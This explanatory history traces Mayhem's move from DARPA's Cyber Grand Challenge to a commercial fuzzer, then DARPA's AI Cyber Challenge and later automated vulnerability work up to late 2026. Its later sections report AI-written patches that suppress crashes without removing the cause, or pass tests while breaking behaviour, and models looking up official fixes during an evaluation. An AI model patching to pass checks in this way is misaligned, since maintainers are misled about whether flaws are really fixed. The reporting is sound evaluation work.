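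Private customers included Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. David Haynes, an engineer there, used Mayhem to test image-resizing software, giving it sample photos to start from. Mayhem altered them until one crashed the program and exposed an unknown bug, and Cloudflare made the tool a standard part of its security work, Simonite reported. The Stack also listed the consulting firm Deloitte as a customer. In 2022 Mayhem's developer raised $21 million in a round led by New Enterprise Associates and Koch Disruptive Technologies, bringing its total funding to at least $36 million, according to CRN's *Bugcrowd Acquires Mayhem Security To Boost Autonomous App Testing*.

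ForAllSecure renamed itself Mayhem Security. On November 4, 2025, Bugcrowd (2025) announced that it had bought the company for an undisclosed price. Bugcrowd runs programs in which outside hackers look for flaws in its clients' software. It planned to add Mayhem's automated tests to its platform so that clients could check software before release as well as after. CyberScoop reported in *Bugcrowd acquires Mayhem Security to advance AI-powered security testing* that all 11 employees joined Bugcrowd and that Brumley became its chief AI and science officer.

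Bugcrowd told the trade publication SecurityWeek that buying Mayhem had nearly doubled its valuation. Kovacs, in *Bugcrowd Acquires Application Security Firm Mayhem*, noted that Bugcrowd was reportedly worth over $1 billion in February 2024 and that there seemed to be no newer figure. If that value still held, Mayhem, which had 11 employees, would have added close to $1 billion. Nobody can check Bugcrowd's claim without a published valuation, and the claim is not evidence of what Bugcrowd paid.

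### The product and the contest machine

The product kept the half of Mayhem that finds bugs and dropped most of the half that repairs them.

| Function | Contest machine, 2016 | Commercial product |
|---|---|---|
| Programs it could test | DECREE programs | Linux programs, and later web interfaces |
| Proof of a flaw | Control of two processor registers, or a memory leak | An input that triggers the fault, with a command to reproduce it |
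| Regression tests | Generated automatically to judge patches | Generated automatically for the customer's developers |
| Patching compiled programs | Automatic | Not in the first product, and not on the 2025 product list |
| Deciding when to deploy a patch | Automatic | Left to the customer |
| Attacking other machines | Required by the game | Set aside |
| Analysis of software components | None | Added by 2025 |

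Moving Mayhem from DECREE to Linux took years. DARPA had supplied each program in a standard form, but a product had to accept whatever a customer used. Brumley told Eversden that a contest machine "only has to work for the developers", but ForAllSecure had to install its product repeatedly at unfamiliar sites.

In ForAllSecure's *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense*, Brumley gave several reasons for leaving out automatic patching. Early customers cared most about finding flaws, and each of Mayhem's functions would take years to turn into a product. Lawyers also thought that a customer who let Mayhem alter another company's software might break the license or lose the right to support. Brumley said the company could probably solve the legal problem, and he promised early customers a first look at automatic repair.

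In the 2019 interview, Brumley described a more practical obstacle. An automatic patch is safe only if someone can test the patched program, and most organizations had no suitable tests. One potential customer tested its software by installing it on a vehicle and flying it. Brumley told them Mayhem was probably not right for them. In CGC, the organizers ran functionality tests on the patched programs, and a team with a faulty patch lost only points.

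He dropped the machine's offensive functions because he considered defense more important, Simonite reported. The product still has to show that a bug is real, which it does with a reproducible crash. That is weaker proof than the shell-opening exploits of 2012 or the register control that CGC required, but it is usually enough for a developer who intends to fix the bug anyway.

By the time of the sale, the company also tested APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data over a network. Another product identified the outside components an application used while running and compared them with the application's software bill of materials, the list of components it contains. According to Bugcrowd's announcement, this product could automatically remove risky components and unused code. This is a much simpler kind of automatic repair than rewriting the faulty part of a compiled program.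 The company also sold practice environments for training language models to work with real software.

In 2019, Brumley expected a self-defending computer system to be on sale within 10 to 15 years. Mayhem's 2025 product list did not include one.

### A lasting product or a packaged fuzzer

Mayhem can be seen as a rare contest prototype that became a product, with military users from 2017 and a buyer nine years after the final. But the small company behind it could also be seen as selling a method that anyone could get free. At least three other CGC teams used the free fuzzer AFL, according to GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*. In 2019, Google released a fuzzing tool that it credited with finding more than 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser.

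Brumley recommended AFL in the 2019 interview, then listed what Mayhem added. AFL users usually had to recompile a program and make it read from a file, while Mayhem could test an ordinary web server through its network port. AFL also slowed down on more than about 16 processor cores, a limit that ForAllSecure had worked to remove. These were gains in convenience and speed, and the only different method on his list was symbolic execution.

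ForAllSecure's best public evidence for symbolic execution comes from an engineer's test of objdump, a standard tool for inspecting compiled programs. Other people had already fuzzed its code heavily, and reports of new bugs had tailed off. In about 60 hours on one workstation, Mayhem found 12 bugs that received entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The engineer credited the combination of fuzzing and symbolic execution in the company's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software*, but reported no run with the fuzzer alone, so the test can't separate the solver's effect from that of a faster fuzzer. Independent tests of other hybrid fuzzers found modest gains on the contest programs and often none on larger software.

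The evidence that Mayhem was convenient is stronger because it comes from a customer. Haynes told Simonite that few companies used fuzzing because most tools had to be carefully adapted to each program, and that Mayhem's adaptability let Cloudflare use fuzzing more routinely. ForAllSecure's main achievement was probably making a known method easy enough for ordinary engineering teams to use.

Ruoyu Wang, who had competed against Mayhem with Shellphish, told Simonite in 2020 that automatic bug finders were useful but not much help with complex internet services. He thought they should detect when they were stuck and request human help. Mayhem's developers had seen the value of such help at DEF CON, where Rebert had to correct the swapped traffic records for the machine.

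## The AI Cyber Challenge as successor

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA and the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest for systems that use large language models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The prizes totaled $29.5 million. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in 2025.

### Who called it a successor

The label "successor" came from competitors and researchers. In a 2024 post about its entry, Trail of Bits called CGC the "spiritual predecessor" of AIxCC. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) called AIxCC a "spiritual successor" to CGC in *SoK*, a detailed study of the final. Many of them had competed in or organized AIxCC, and they note that the paper is not an official DARPA statement. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) wrote in *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's report, that AIxCC "builds on that foundation", meaning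 CGC's.

DARPA did not compare the AI Cyber Challenge to CGC when it reported results. DARPA (2024) announced the seven finalists without mentioning CGC. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) named the winners and called the contest "first-of-its-kind", also without mentioning CGC. In DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025), only one speaker mentioned CGC. He was Tyler Nighswander, a competitor from the security company Theori who had been on the team that won CGC.

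DARPA kept working on the problem between the contests through Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security (CHESS), a program under way by January 2019. CHESS aimed to have automated tools work with human analysts instead of replacing them. *ACES Phase I* (Kerley, 2021) described the test programs that the security company Cromulence wrote for CHESS. Kerley wrote that much of the company's understanding of the problem came from CGC, but that the new work had to "advance beyond CGC".

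Cromulence kept CGC's functionality tests, reference attacks and register-control proof, but moved the programs from DECREE to ordinary Linux. The CGC programs that competitors had broken averaged 430 on a measure of how much a program's code branches, so Cromulence set a minimum difficulty by requiring the programs for evaluating CHESS to score above 500.

### What carried over

In both contests, a machine had to find flaws, prove them and patch them without human help. "There's no human in the loop," AIxCC's program manager, Andrew Carney, said in SIGNAL Media's *AI Cyber Challenge Prepares for Final Battle*. AIxCC also kept the term "cyber reasoning system", and DARPA again used DEF CON as the venue.

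Several CGC competitors returned for AIxCC. Trail of Bits, which had taken part in CGC's qualifier, came second. Theori, Nighswander's team, came third, and Shellphish, which had come third in CGC in 2016, came fifth.

Others returned in different roles. The AI Cyber Challenge's stage schedule for DEF CON in August 2025 lists Mayhem's David Brumley as a scoring advisor and a Cromulence employee as a challenge author. It also lists an "Autonomous System Demo" by Mike Walker but does not identify the system. Because the schedule was subject to change, it shows only that the organizers planned for him to appear.

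Trail of Bits also planned to adapt the design of its CGC machine, Cyberdyne, for AIxCC. Cyberdyne had spread the work over many independent nodes so that a failure in one did not stop the others. In 2024 the company meant to keep language models away from tasks that required a lot of reasoning, because in its own tests they had been no better than novices at finding flaws in source code. By the final, its system Buttercup used them to write both patches and the inputs that trigger flaws. The company spent $21,100 on language models during the final, more than any team except the winner.

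All seven finalists used fuzzing, but only the winner, Team Atlanta, also used symbolic execution, which had been central to Mayhem and Driller.

### What changed

| | CGC final, 2016 | AIxCC final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 82 small compiled programs for DECREE | 53 projects based on real C and Java software |
| Source code | Withheld | Supplied |
| Running time | About 9 hours | About 143 hours |
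| Proof of a flaw | Register control or a memory leak | A crash or similar fault |
| Attacks on rivals | Part of the game | None |
| Language models | None | $50,000 in credits per team |
| Open release of the systems | Left to the teams | Required |

The biggest change was in the software. The qualifier programs of 2015 averaged a few thousand lines, while the code bases in AIxCC ranged from 16,000 lines to 4.9 million. Most of the flaws were still synthetic. The organizers based them on past flaws but wrote them from scratch, so that a language model could not reproduce the answers from its training data. A few were plainly artificial, such as back doors that were marked with the word "flag" and that a patch only had to delete.

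AIxCC also valued patches more highly than CGC, which had given defense and attack equal weight. A proof earned 2 points and a patch 6 if submitted immediately, falling to half that at the deadline. A system could earn up to 1 point for judging whether a static analyzer's warning was correct. It could gain or lose up to 7 points for how it grouped the proofs, patches and warnings that belonged to the same flaw. The organizers based these weights on how much of a developer's time each result would save or waste.

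They then reduced the total for each project based on the share of wrong submissions. The reduction was negligible at 90 percent accuracy, 6 percent at 50 percent accuracy and 13 percent at 40 percent accuracy. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of correct submissions. A system with 20 points on a project and half its submissions correct would keep 20 × (1 − 0.5⁴) = 18.75 points. Systems could therefore experiment with little effect on their scores, but lost more points if they submitted mostly guesses.

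To compete in the final and accept prizes, teams had to agree to release their systems under an open-source license. After CGC, Shellphish had chosen to release its system this way, but ForAllSecure had not.

### The 2025 final

The semifinal in August 2024 used five projects, including the Linux kernel. The systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, and Team Atlanta's system also found a real bug in the database SQLite. Teams could score for a patch only if their own system had proved the flaw existed, which hurt systems that were better at patching than finding. In the final, the organizers tested each patch against the proofs from all teams.

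The scored round of the final began on June 26, 2025. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing in addition to its language-model credits. Of the 53 projects, 48 counted toward the score. These contained 63 planted flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. In 16 of them, the systems had to search the whole code base, and in the other 32, they received a change to the code and had to find any flaw it introduced.

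Zhang and colleagues gave the following results.

| Team | Score | Correct proofs | Correct patches | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 100% | 84% | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 90% | 79% | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 62% | 32% | $31,800 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 80% | 23% | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 90% | 100% | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 91% | 75% | $39,800 |
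| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 100% | 33% | $7,800 |

They attributed most of the gap to stability. Team Atlanta's system scored in all seven phases of the round. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but nearly stopped scoring after the third and fourth phases. The likely trigger was a project based on Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, which took up about a terabyte of disk space once built. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for proofs but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code.

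These explanations are partly guesswork because the teams uploaded only selected logs. The study's leaders also came from Team Atlanta, although they reported that their own system silently failed on every project based on Apache POI, a library for Office files.

AIxCC gave an idle system no points, unlike CGC, which Mayhem had won despite its long stall. AIxCC also penalized inaccuracy, which lost Theori 16.3 points. Without that penalty, Theori would have finished second, ahead of Trail of Bits.

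### Fuzzing, language models and faulty patches

Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the planted flaws after the contest to see how hard they were to find, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours at a time. In three runs, the fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws. They found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often had to follow stricter formats. The test was easier than the contest because the researchers fuzzed only the parts of each project that they knew led to a planted flaw. The organizers had also made some C flaws easy to find to test patching. Even so, the researchers concluded that a system combining plain fuzzing with a basic patching tool could have finished in the top three if it had run reliably.

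The finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzers missed, 15 of them in projects where the systems received a code change. A language model could read the change, identify the flaw and write an input to trigger it. Models also helped with complex formats, such as a PDF containing a form, and with text that a program decoded or decompressed before use. A model could infer the format from the source code and write a Python script that produced a valid input. Driller's solver had similarly generated inputs for its fuzzer.

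Nobody reran the systems without their language models, so the evidence that the models helped is indirect. It comes mainly from three teams that added language models to mostly ordinary fuzzing. All three found flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. The models still did poorly on long chains of exact steps, and every system missed the same two flaws in the data-transfer tool curl, which required several cryptographic transformations in a row.

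Patches were harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues gave a working proof of each flaw to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and to a simple patching agent from Team Atlanta's system. Experts rejected 20 of the 53 Claude Code patches that built correctly, stopped the proof from working and passed the project's tests. They rejected 26 of 57 such patches from the simpler agent.

Some of these patches hid the crash without removing its cause, for example by putting a fixed limit on an endless loop. Others changed what the program did. One fix to an image library produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures, and the project's tests did not detect the error.

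Among the finalists that submitted more than 20 patches, Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits had the lowest error rates, at 16 and 21 percent. Shellphish filtered its patches strictly and submitted only 11, all of them correct. AIxCC's organizers reviewed patches by hand after the round. CGC had relied on automated tests and rivals' attacks, so a patch with a subtle error could have kept its points in that contest.

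### Different counts of the same flaws

DARPA first reported that the final contained 70 planted flaws, a number Kim and colleagues also used, but later corrected it to 63. The systems found 54, so the correction raised their success rate from 77 to 86 percent. They patched 43, which DARPA described as 68 percent of the flaws "identified". That percentage is the share of all 63 planted flaws, and the systems patched 80 percent of the 54 they found.

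Counts of previously unknown flaws differ more. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues counted 25 in ten projects, with patches for 12. Woeste, of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, reported in *Hack to the Future* that engineers had reproduced 27 candidate flaws. The fund handled the reports to the software's maintainers.

None of them explains the differences. DARPA published its figure on the day it named the winners, so later checking may account for the higher figures. Some of the 27 fell outside what a project treats as a security problem, and Google's fuzzing service had already found one. The safest reading is that the systems found about two dozen real bugs, an unknown number of which mattered for security.

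DARPA reported an average cost of $152 per task but did not define "task". The seven teams spent about $355,500 in total, or roughly $960 per team for each of the 53 projects.

### Releases, new employers and new contracts

Four teams released their systems on the day of the results, and the other three did so by late September 2025. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes, up to $200,000 per team, for getting the technology into critical software.

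The released systems were hard to adopt because the teams had built them for large cloud clusters and budgets of hundreds of dollars per project. Trail of Bits therefore released a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop. The Open Source Security Foundation now hosts two projects that came out of the contest. One, FuzzingBrain, has found 62 flaws in 26 projects, according to Woeste. Maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36, which is better evidence of practical value than the contest score.

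Taesoo Kim, Team Atlanta's leader, moved to Microsoft with several teammates, and they built a system there named MDASH. Kim said in Microsoft's *From research to reality* that MDASH uses more than 100 specialized agents to look for particular kinds of flaw. Other agents argue over whether each finding is real, one in the role of a defensive developer and another in the role of an attacker. Kim said AIxCC had influenced everything the team had done at Microsoft.

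Theori continued to work for DARPA. *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (Business Wire, 2026), a company press release, announced that Theori's subsidiary Xint would examine messaging apps used by the US military. In a one-hour scan for its application to DARPA, Xint found three bugs that crashed Signal's Android app.

### Finding and patching in late 2026

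On November 4, 2026, OpenAI reported a much larger result than any in AIxCC. Its *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated pipeline that validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and generated patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million. All were local privilege escalations, which let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the pipeline used an unreleased model and built a working exploit for each flaw. A working exploit is stronger proof than the crashes that AIxCC accepted. A third of the flaws were under public discussion, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

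The 948 patches are those the pipeline generated, not those that maintainers accepted. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (August 2026) gives a reason for caution. The researchers asked two models, ChatGPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, to fix six recently disclosed flaws. They analyzed 6,080 patches, after excluding 400 attempts in which a model had looked for the official fix.

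| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed how the software behaved | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Accurate guidance raised the share of clean fixes to only 31 percent, and wrong guidance lowered it to 15 percent. These rates do not apply directly to OpenAI's patches. The researchers chose flaws that needed changes in several places, and some of their prompts were deliberately misleading. 1Password also acknowledged that its cost limits and default settings may have held the models back. OpenAI used a specialized model, and a working exploit can be used to test each patch. But Zhang and colleagues had found that a patch can stop the known attack, pass the tests and still be wrong.

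Checking vulnerability reports has become a bottleneck as their number grows. Linux releases 6.9 to 6.19 had about 500 recorded vulnerabilities each, while version 7.2 had more than 1,500, and AI tools found most of the recent ones, according to TechSpot. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a project to help open-source maintainers, Trail of Bits engineers review every finding by hand because the models produce so many false alarms, whereas Walker had wanted the whole process to run without people.

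Accounts of this later work seldom go back as far as the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016. Kim credited AIxCC for the work at Microsoft, and Theori, in its press release, dates its relationship with DARPA from that contest. Woeste also starts with AIxCC. The 1Password study and OpenAI's summary of its kernel project mention neither contest.
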